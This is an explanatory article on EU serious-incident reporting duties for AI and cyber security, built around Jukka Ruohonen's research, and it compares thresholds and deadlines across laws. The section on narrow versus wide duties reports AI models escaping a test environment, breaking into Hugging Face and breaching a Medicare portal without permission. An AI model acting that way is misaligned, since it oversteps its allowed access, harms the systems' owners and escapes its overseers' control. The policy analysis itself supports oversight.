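# Jukka Ruohonen's work on incident reporting in EU law, and what it means for AI systems

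## Who is Jukka Ruohonen, and what does EU law require when an AI system causes serious harm?

Jukka Ruohonen is a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark who studies how European Union law regulates cyber security and product safety. Several of his studies concern incident reporting, an organisation's legal duty to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong with its product or service. EU cyber security law has contained such duties for about a decade. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, added one for AI in 2024. Its Article 73 requires companies that supply certain AI systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. Ruohonen has written no study of that duty. But the cyber security laws he studies raise much the same questions about what companies should report and what authorities can do with the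 reports.

Jukka Ruohonen is an assistant professor in Sønderborg, according to his Internet Policy Review author profile, *Jukka Ruohonen*. A University of Southern Denmark supervision record, *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*, places him at the Maersk Mc-Kinney Moller Institute and its Center for Industrial Software. The bibliography page *Jukka Ruohonen* lists at least 98 papers between 2015 and 2025, most of them on software and its security. In some papers he reads EU laws and policy documents article by article, and in others he statistically analyzes public data such as vulnerability databases or the fines that data protection authorities impose.

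His main work on reporting dates from 2024 onwards. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), written with Paul Timmers, covers how manufacturers must report security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025), written with Rindell and Busetti, examines how EU law relates incidents to crises. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) covers the CRA's reporting duties as part of a wider analysis of risk, and *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) is an empirical study of the EU's new public register of security flaws. He has also reviewed the literature on NIS2, the directive that makes operators of important services report significant cyber incidents.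 None of these works focuses on AI incidents. His short paper *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) does discuss the AI Act, but it is about whether developers may lawfully correct discriminatory bias in an AI system.

### The four harms

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of unresolved research questions, quotes the list, which in substance runs:

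- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to health;
- (b) critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation;
- (c) someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, as when a hiring system unlawfully discriminates;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The deadline for a report depends on the kind of harm, and some providers have to report only harms under (c).

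Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which face the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. A system can be high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

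### From harm to report

The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the member state where it occurred. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products on the market. Under Article 26, a deployer, which uses the system professionally, must inform the provider first and then the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. If it cannot reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident itself.

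The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of the day it (or, where applicable, the deployer) became aware of the incident. Suppose an AI system for ranking emergency calls places a caller too low, the caller suffers lasting injury, and the provider learns of this on 1 March. If its engineers conclude on 5 March that the ranking probably delayed the ambulance, the provider must report immediately. If they are still unsure, it has until 16 March.

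If the caller had died, the outer limit would be 10 days, and the duty to report would also start sooner, as soon as the provider suspected a causal relationship. The limit falls to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure under point (b) and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of laws protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Two days is very little time to find out why a complex system failed, but the article lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later.

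After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters in practice for software because an engineer's first instinct after a failure is to patch the system, which can destroy the evidence.

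The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation. These can go as far as withdrawing or recalling a product. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. National authorities must also notify the European Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it.

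Some providers have a much narrower duty under Article 73. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting obligations under other EU legislation, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights, point (c). The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. So if a diagnostic system contributes to a patient's death, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, and there may be no report of it under the AI Act. This spares companies from filing twice, but it also means that Article 73 reports, once they begin to arrive, will not be a full count of the serious harm that high-risk AI causes in Europe.

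### General-purpose models

A separate duty covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.

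Article 55 contains no number of days. The provider must report "without undue delay", and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national and EU rules, counts the missing period as a gap in an otherwise enforceable duty. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills it. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to deadlines for a first report, which closely track those of Article 73:

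| Kind of incident | Article 73, high-risk AI systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach involving the model, including theft of its weights | no separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
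| Breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days (2 if a widespread infringement) | 15 days |

The five-day row is the main addition, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may not yet have caused any of the four harms, but the developer can no longer control the copy. The code also goes further than Article 73 on follow-up, requiring signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed has only the phrase "without undue delay" as guidance on timing. The Commission has issued a reporting template for both signatories and non-signatories, and act legal notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

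### Reports that go to the AI Office

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redirected some reports about high-risk systems by giving the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, a category that starts at 45 million monthly users under EU law. National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group, including AI in products under Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure and AI for the administration of justice.

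New Article 75(1a) follows that division. Providers of high-risk systems in the two groups report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Article 73's deadlines and investigation rules also apply. A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model would therefore report to the AI Office, while a start-up with a similar tool built on the same model would report to a national authority. If the same underlying fault affected both tools, the two reports could go to different bodies.

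Under Article 73 the report goes to the country where the harm happened, whereas Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to pass the information promptly to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a company with its European office in Ireland markets a system that injures someone in Spain, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require it to tell the Spanish authority, although it could presumably do so under the Act's general provisions on cooperation.

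The new rules are firmer on penalties. Article 75c lets the AI Office fine providers it supervises for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions not covered by its main list of finable breaches. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems that no provider with a high-risk system on the market has to report under it yet.

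The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the core high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The amendments do not change the date for Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe points out that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original timetable. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1, so Article 73 binds no one until Article 6 applies.

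Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. This exemption covers every system on sale today, however one reads Article 6. It resolves most of the objection that Article 73 already applies because a provider can tell from Annex III that its hiring tool is high-risk, and because the recitals speak of postponing the "obligations" in Chapter III, which do not include Article 73. This is an inference from the text, and no court has ruled on it. Pinsent Masons (2026), writing shortly before the amendments were adopted, reached the same practical result by counting incident reporting among the delayed rules.

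Article 60 allows developers to test Annex III systems in real-world conditions before sale, and requires them to report serious incidents during these tests under Article 73. A system under test is not yet on the market, so Article 111(2) does not exempt it. However, the amended text does not make clear whether Article 60 can apply before Article 6 does, so it is uncertain whether developers running such tests must report incidents today.

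The exemption in Article 111(2) will also still apply after the postponed deadline. According to the recitals, once a single unit of a system has lawfully reached the market before the deadline, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that a private employer buys in 2029 could fall outside Article 73 if the same model was first sold in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption will depend largely on which software updates count as a significant change in design.

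The Digital Omnibus moves machinery to the part of Annex I whose products Article 73 does not cover. It also obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

Only the duty on general-purpose models applies so far. It took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The National Law Review confirms that the amendments did not delay it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At the end of 2026, serious-incident reporting under the AI Act therefore involves a small number of large developers reporting to a single office in the Commission.

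Providers of high-risk systems have meanwhile been preparing from draft guidance. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared that September, nearly two months late, and describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. The consultation on the draft and its reporting template ran until 7 November 2025, according to the Commission. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after 22 May 2026, recorded that the final guidance had still not appeared. The high-risk rules are now a year or more away, so the Commission has time to revise the draft, including its reading of what the four harms cover.

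## What counts as a reportable incident, and where should the threshold lie?

Ruohonen has not proposed a threshold for reporting AI incidents. His closest work concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about two kinds of security problem: "actively exploited vulnerabilities" and "severe incidents". This requirement has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

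### Actively exploited vulnerabilities

Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) examine the first trigger in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*. A flaw is actively exploited when "reliable evidence" shows that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission, even if the attack hurt no one. A manufacturer that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw in its own product has nothing to report if nobody has used the flaw. Good-faith testing by a security researcher does not count as exploitation.

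The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national CSIRT (a computer security incident response team) and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. It must then send an update within 72 hours and, in Ruohonen and Timmers's account, a final report within two weeks. Under the regulation itself, the two weeks start only when a fix or other mitigation is available, so the final report on a flaw that is hard to repair could come months after the first warning.

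The United States has a similar concept, "known exploited vulnerabilities", which its cyber security agency, CISA, lists in a public catalogue. As Ruohonen and Timmers explain, CISA lists a flaw only under three conditions:

- it has an identifier in the international CVE numbering system;
- there is reliable evidence that someone has executed malicious code to exploit it, or has tried to;
- there is a clear remedy, such as an update or a workaround.

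CISA counts an attempted attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts attackers, as exploitation. The CRA probably would not, because it requires that someone "has exploited" the flaw. But CISA lists a flaw only if it has an identifier and a remedy, and the CRA's definition requires neither. If attackers start using a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, CISA will not list it yet, but the manufacturer must warn the European authorities within a day. The difference makes sense because administrators use CISA's catalogue to decide what to patch, while the CRA's reports are meant to alert authorities.

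Ruohonen and Timmers worry about the words "reliable evidence" and ask whose evidence counts. If manufacturers alone decide, they may report too little. Public authorities provide some check because they have their own sources of threat intelligence and can inspect products in coordinated "sweeps", so a manufacturer that kept quiet may later be found to have broken the law. Open-source foundations, by contrast, may never see the attack, because they develop software but mostly do not run it. Ruohonen and Timmers do not discuss AI here, but many AI providers are in the same position. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool does not normally see the decisions its customers make with it.

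Ruohonen's work is less settled on the CRA's other reporting trigger, the severe incident. The 2024 paper traces the term to Article 6(6) of NIS2, which only defines incidents in general. A later paper, *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, points to Article 14(5) of the CRA, which contains the criteria for severity. Under that provision, an incident can be severe even if it is only capable of undermining a product's protection of important data or functions. Ruohonen and Timmers concede that it is unclear what separates a severe incident from an ordinary one, or from a "significant" incident under NIS2.

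### Event, risk or harm

In the later paper, Ruohonen, Jesper Løffler Nielsen and Jakub Skórczynski compare how the concept of risk is worded in five EU laws, leaving out case law. The laws are the CRA, NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cybersecurity Act on certification, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), which also covers natural disasters and terrorism. In all five, they found the conventional idea of risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its impact. None explicitly recognises an acceptable or residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions.

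They also found it odd that Article 14 of the CRA, which covers mandatory reporting, does not explicitly mention risk, although the rest of the law is strongly risk-based. They do not explain the omission. A plausible reason is that reporting has to be fast. Within 24 hours, a manufacturer can often establish that someone has exploited a flaw, but not how much damage may follow.

Data protection law makes reporting depend on risk. An organisation must report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must tell the people affected only if that risk is high. Ruohonen and his co-authors conclude that an organisation has to report only when a breach has an actual impact. That seems too strong, since the legal test is whether a risk is likely, and the theft of a customer database can be reportable before anyone misuses the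 data.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report only after one of the four harms has happened. An AI provider whose system narrowly avoids killing someone therefore has no duty to report under that article, even though a software company may have to report an exploited flaw that has hurt nobody. This is odd, because the Commission describes the Article 73 duty as an early warning system.

Whichever trigger a legislator chooses, much depends on adjectives such as "severe", "significant" and "imminent", and the five laws leave many of them undefined. Ruohonen and his co-authors mention the AI Act only in passing, but they cite research in which practitioners had difficulty understanding what "significant harm" and even "fundamental rights" mean under it.

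### How the Commission reads the AI Act's definition

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 addresses several of these words. It sets a low bar for an incident or malfunction, which can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. Whether it is reportable then depends on causation and the seriousness of the harm.

**"Directly or indirectly".** An AI system causes a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or probably would not have, without the incident or malfunction. This holds even when a human decision comes in between. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and mistreats the patient, the system has indirectly caused the harm. But the Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected use or errors by the system's users. Providers could rely heavily on this exclusion, since they can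 often argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake.

The draft sets a fairly low bar for "serious" harm to health, which includes any condition that requires a stay in hospital. Its test for property is hard to follow. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost of repair is "not decisive", yet the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. One of the examples of a serious disruption to infrastructure is "disruption in social and economic activities", which would cover almost any large power cut.

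The word "irreversible" has to exclude most infrastructure failures. The draft's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, and the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct or of a power substation that would take years to replace. Duration alone does not seem to matter. A week-long blackout would not qualify as irreversible if everything worked again afterwards, although any deaths it caused would count separately. If a provider cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, it should file an initial report.

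The Act does not require a breach of fundamental rights obligations to be serious before it must be reported. In its draft, the Commission interprets the Act as if it did, and would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere" with rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. This is hard to reconcile with one of the draft's own examples of indirect harm, in which a single person loses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. That case alone would presumably be too small to report.

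### Three objections to the definition

A provider may be unable to detect a breach of fundamental rights. Discrimination is harder to see than a death because it usually appears only when someone compares many decisions, and courts can take years to decide whether a pattern is unlawful. The Commission's large-scale reading helps a little, because large patterns are easier to find and a provider need not examine every disputed decision. Deployers must also tell providers about serious incidents they identify. But a pattern spread thinly over 200 employers may be invisible to each of them, and the provider will find it only if it collects data from all 200. Ruohonen and Timmers's question about whose evidence counts applies at least as strongly here as in cyber security.

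The draft also treats causation one system at a time. Suppose two companies' trading or logistics agents each behave as their providers intended, but together produce a shortage of medicines. The Commission's causal test can handle this if removing either system would have prevented the shortage. It works less well if either system alone would have been enough to cause it, because each provider can then say the shortage would have happened anyway. In both cases, a provider may have records of only its own system. A later version of the guidance could partly solve this by requiring a report from every provider whose system contributed materially.

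The most important objection is that the definition omits near misses. The omission comes from the Act itself as well as the Commission's reading, because Article 3(49) covers incidents that "lead to" harm, and guidance cannot add events that almost did. Other definitions are wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also counts situations in which an AI system "very nearly caused" real-world harm.

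### Where other laws set the threshold

The AI Act's four harms closely resemble those in the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the European Commission quotes in its draft. The OECD calls an event that could cause harm an "AI hazard" rather than an incident. Its definition of a serious incident requires a breach of rights to be serious, so the Commission's narrow reading brings the AI Act closer to it. But the OECD also covers harm from the development of an AI system, so its definition can include incidents that happen before release.

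California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, have quite different thresholds:

| Instrument | What triggers a report | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; serious breach of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | None, since it is a definition and not a duty |
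| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| DORA | An incident that affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion that may cause data loss or passes at least two numerical or other thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |

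The American deadlines and the comparison of the two definitions come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). SB 53, as enacted, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

DORA's numbers are much lower. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, the thresholds include effects on more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 clients, more than two hours' downtime for a critical function, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check most of these figures during an outage. Discrimination has no obvious equivalent, but for AI systems that provide a continuous service, such as emergency dispatch, similar numbers would be easier to apply than "serious and irreversible".

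Many countries have no reporting threshold to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists 105 records on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them are confirmed findings that a jurisdiction lacks a particular rule.

### A narrow duty or a wide one?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cyber security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the state's law, SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, thinks its narrow scope was a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI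 hacks*). OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable, though they warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover it, because the attack caused none of the four harms. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The AI Office has judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

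Another question is when the duty begins. Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes this gap and another. In the wiki case, OpenAI again filed a report, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm and it was unclear which deadline, if any, applied.

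GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues for a much wider reporting duty that would cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigation of the most serious cases. Its main argument is that even the limited, voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete safety lessons, and the present rules do not guarantee that anyone will investigate the next breach. Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

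The main arguments for a narrow duty are that it limits the number of reports and makes clear what must be reported. The European Commission argues in its draft that, without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that call for no action. A death or a destroyed substation is also easier to recognise than a near miss, which has no clear definition. If a recruiter notices that a hiring tool has wrongly rejected a candidate and corrects the decision, that is a near miss, and a large provider's customers might have hundreds a day. A company facing fines for missing any of them would probably report everything or define the term as narrowly as it could. GovAI's proposal to pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports would reduce the fear of penalties, but not the number of events.

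Cyber security law offers a middle way. Ruohonen and Timmers write that under Article 15(2) of the CRA, companies and others may report near misses voluntarily, while exploitation of a flaw is always reportable. NIS2 goes further and classes an incident as significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption.

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches seem to support this approach more than they support a general duty to report near misses. In both, a model gained access to someone else's computers without permission. A legislator could add such access to the list of reportable incidents, including when the model is still in development. The developer would then have to establish only whether the access took place, not how close it came to causing a catastrophe.

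### An attack on a water network

A hypothetical case, not taken from Ruohonen or the Commission, shows how the thresholds work together. In January 2028, after the high-risk rules for Annex III systems have begun to apply, a software company starts selling an AI system that controls pressure in water networks to prevent burst pipes. A utility installs it on its own computers. Assume that the system is a safety component of critical infrastructure, and therefore high-risk. In March, attackers exploit a flaw in the system and close the main valves. A town has no water for six hours before the utility restores the supply. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken.

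The utility must almost certainly report under NIS2, because the attack severely disrupted its service. It owes an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The software company must report under the CRA because attackers have exploited a flaw in its product, regardless of how long the outage lasted. If it had sold the system purely as a cloud service, the CRA might not apply. The AI Act doesn't require a report, because the utility completely reversed the disruption, even though it was serious.

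Now suppose the sudden closure sends a pressure surge through the network and destroys a pumping station, which the utility will have to rebuild. The duties under NIS2 and the CRA stay the same. The disruption is now irreversible, so it is a serious incident under the AI Act, and the utility must tell the software company immediately.

The software company must then report to the market surveillance authority unless it is exempt under Article 73(9), which covers *providers* that already have equivalent reporting duties. NIS2 binds the utility here, not the software company, so on that wording the company would have to report within two days. The company could argue that its CRA duty is equivalent, but CRA reports concern a product's security, not the harm it has caused.

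In its draft, however, the European Commission applies the exemption to whole sectors. Because NIS2 and the CER Directive cover water, the Commission concludes that providers of AI systems for water supply have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. On that reading, the software company would not have to report the destroyed pumping station under the AI Act.

| Law | Who reports | Six-hour outage | Pumping station destroyed |
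|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Utility | Yes | Yes |
| CRA | Software company | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Software company | No | Yes on the article's wording, no on the Commission's draft reading |

The sector-wide reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too. Under that reading, the Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure would also apply to very little, since the draft exempts every infrastructure sector listed in Annex III in the same way. The article's wording seems the better guide. The Commission has said it will later specify how the AI Act's reporting duty interacts with those in NIS2 and the CRA.

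## Can authorities handle the reports, and what can be learned from the data?

Ruohonen's work gives some reason to doubt that Europe's authorities are ready to handle a large number of incident reports. His evidence comes from cyber security and consumer products, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### When an incident becomes a crisis

Most cyber incidents involve one organisation and perhaps one national CSIRT. NIS2 calls an incident "large-scale" if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. In *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, Ruohonen, Kalle Rindell and Simone Busetti conclude from laws and policy documents that the EU uses "cyber security crisis" to mean a large-scale incident.

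EU law sets a high bar for what counts as a crisis. In 2023, attackers broke into more than twenty Danish energy companies through a firewall flaw for which an update already existed. Denmark's national cyber centre raised the threat level for the whole sector, but Ruohonen and his co-authors do not think the attack qualified as a crisis. They suggest the definition may be too demanding, since a country could reasonably regard a severe national emergency as a crisis in itself.

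Three bodies share the work at EU level:

- the CSIRTs network, which connects the national response teams;
- EU-CyCLONe, a network that NIS2 created to manage large-scale incidents;
- the NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together member states, the Commission and ENISA, and deals mainly with policy and strategy.

A country that cannot cope can also ask an EU cyber security reserve for help. If the crisis needs political coordination, the rotating presidency of the Council activates the EU's response after consulting the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. That decision should rest on a technical analysis, but Ruohonen and his co-authors found it unclear who would carry it out. The documents mention ENISA, Europol, the EU's own CSIRT and its intelligence and satellite bodies. A company must send its first warning within 24 hours, but the warning may then wait while officials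 prepare and hold meetings. This criticism concerns the design, because Europe has had no publicly known large-scale incident that would test it.

The three researchers also expect some poor reports, because short deadlines and penalties may lead companies to report hastily. Their own paper lists required contents such as severity, impact and root cause, so they go too far when they write that the laws do not address what a report should contain. But a company can still write just one vague sentence under a heading such as "root cause".

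Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent of the large-scale incident. If a faulty update caused an emergency-call system to fail in ten countries, ten national authorities might each receive a report and have seven days to act. The NIS2 bodies would have a clear role only if the failure also counted as a cyber incident.

### Which authorities take part

*The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* offers a rare measurement of what European authorities do. ENISA runs the database, which NIS2 required. Ruohonen collected its records on 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities and 1,291 others that ENISA or a national CSIRT had coordinated, meaning it had helped to handle and disclose them. He compared their severity and counted how many of their identifiers each organisation had assigned.

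Authorities from only four of the 27 member states appeared in the data. Spain's authority had assigned more identifiers than all the other public authorities combined. Poland's came second, and Finland's and Slovakia's had handled a few. ENISA's share was about 2.1%.

The exploited flaws had a median severity well above 8 on the standard ten-point scale. Their median on a second score, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, was 73%. The flaws that public authorities had coordinated scored lower on both measures. The two groups had no flaw in common, and Ruohonen infers that the authorities had not been actively checking whether flaws were under attack. Many of the records of exploited flaws came from large vendors, especially Microsoft, or from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE system.

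These figures are a weak test of capacity. They probably leave out CSIRTs that help a company fix a flaw but do not assign the identifier. They also predate the CRA's reporting duty, and the number of flaws coordinated in Europe has risen quickly since late 2024. They do show that a network with 27 national members can depend heavily on one or two of them.

Under the AI Act, most reports about high-risk systems go to market surveillance authorities rather than CSIRTs, so Ruohonen's older work on product safety is more relevant here. *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (Ruohonen, 2021) describes a decentralised system in which some countries lack money, expertise or decent testing facilities. Authorities also interpret the law differently and often have little power to impose sanctions.

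He illustrated the review with 28,129 alerts from RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products, now called Safety Gate. Hungary had filed more alerts than France, a much larger market. The entries did not contain enough information to show whether a recall had followed a warning from the producer, and most did not name the law or standard the product had violated.

The EU has since replaced its main product safety law, so some of this may have improved. The alert system still matters for AI because national authorities, when they notify the Commission of a serious incident under Article 73, must follow a procedure in the market surveillance regulation that uses it. If the AI entries have as little detail as those Ruohonen examined, the Commission will know that incidents happened but not much about why.

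### One portal for cyber security, several addresses for AI

Manufacturers file all their CRA reports through a single website, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which opened in September 2026. Each company registers two representatives, and for now only they can submit reports, according to *Manufacturers* (2026) by Finland's national cyber security centre (NCSC-FI). The centre expects that from spring 2027 companies will be able to file directly from their own systems.

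The CSIRT that first receives a report must pass it on to the CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is available. The CSIRT may delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds, according to the European Commission. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti thought that the authorities should presumably also warn operators that use the product, but could not tell how this would work.

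The AI Act has no single reporting portal. Reports go to national authorities or the AI Office, depending on the system and its provider. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish these reports. They are right about publication but slightly overstate the problem with consolidation. The Commission houses the AI Office and will receive notice of every serious incident that national authorities learn of, so it could build a combined record, although the Act does not clearly require it to.

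In November 2025, the Commission proposed that ENISA run a single entry point for incident reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the CER Directive and the EU's electronic identity rules. The proposal does not cover the AI Act. If an attack on a bank's credit-scoring system exposed customers' data and caused unlawful discrimination, the bank could file its DORA and GDPR reports through the single entry point, but it would still have to send any AI Act report elsewhere.

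The entry point is in a different bill from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) still listed the package as proposals in April, and a final text could cover different laws.

### What the public databases collect

Since Article 73 has produced no body of reports yet, researchers mostly work with databases built from the news. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, members of the public submit reports, and editors filter them and group those about the same event. It contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Ruohonen cites this database in his product safety review, where he briefly mentions Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

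The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then decide whether each AI-related event is an incident, a hazard or neither, write a summary and merge similar cases. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, although the same page also gives an average of 30. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It collects coverage for only four days after an event, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

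Both databases miss harm that never becomes news. They contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
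| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from usage data, harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The last row is a rough estimate that extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot and fills several gaps with assumptions. Even if it is ten times too high, the databases contain almost none of the cases. Mengesha and colleagues also estimate that conversations in which users sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, while the total number of bad conversations rose. The news counts also rose, but they don't show the fall in the share.

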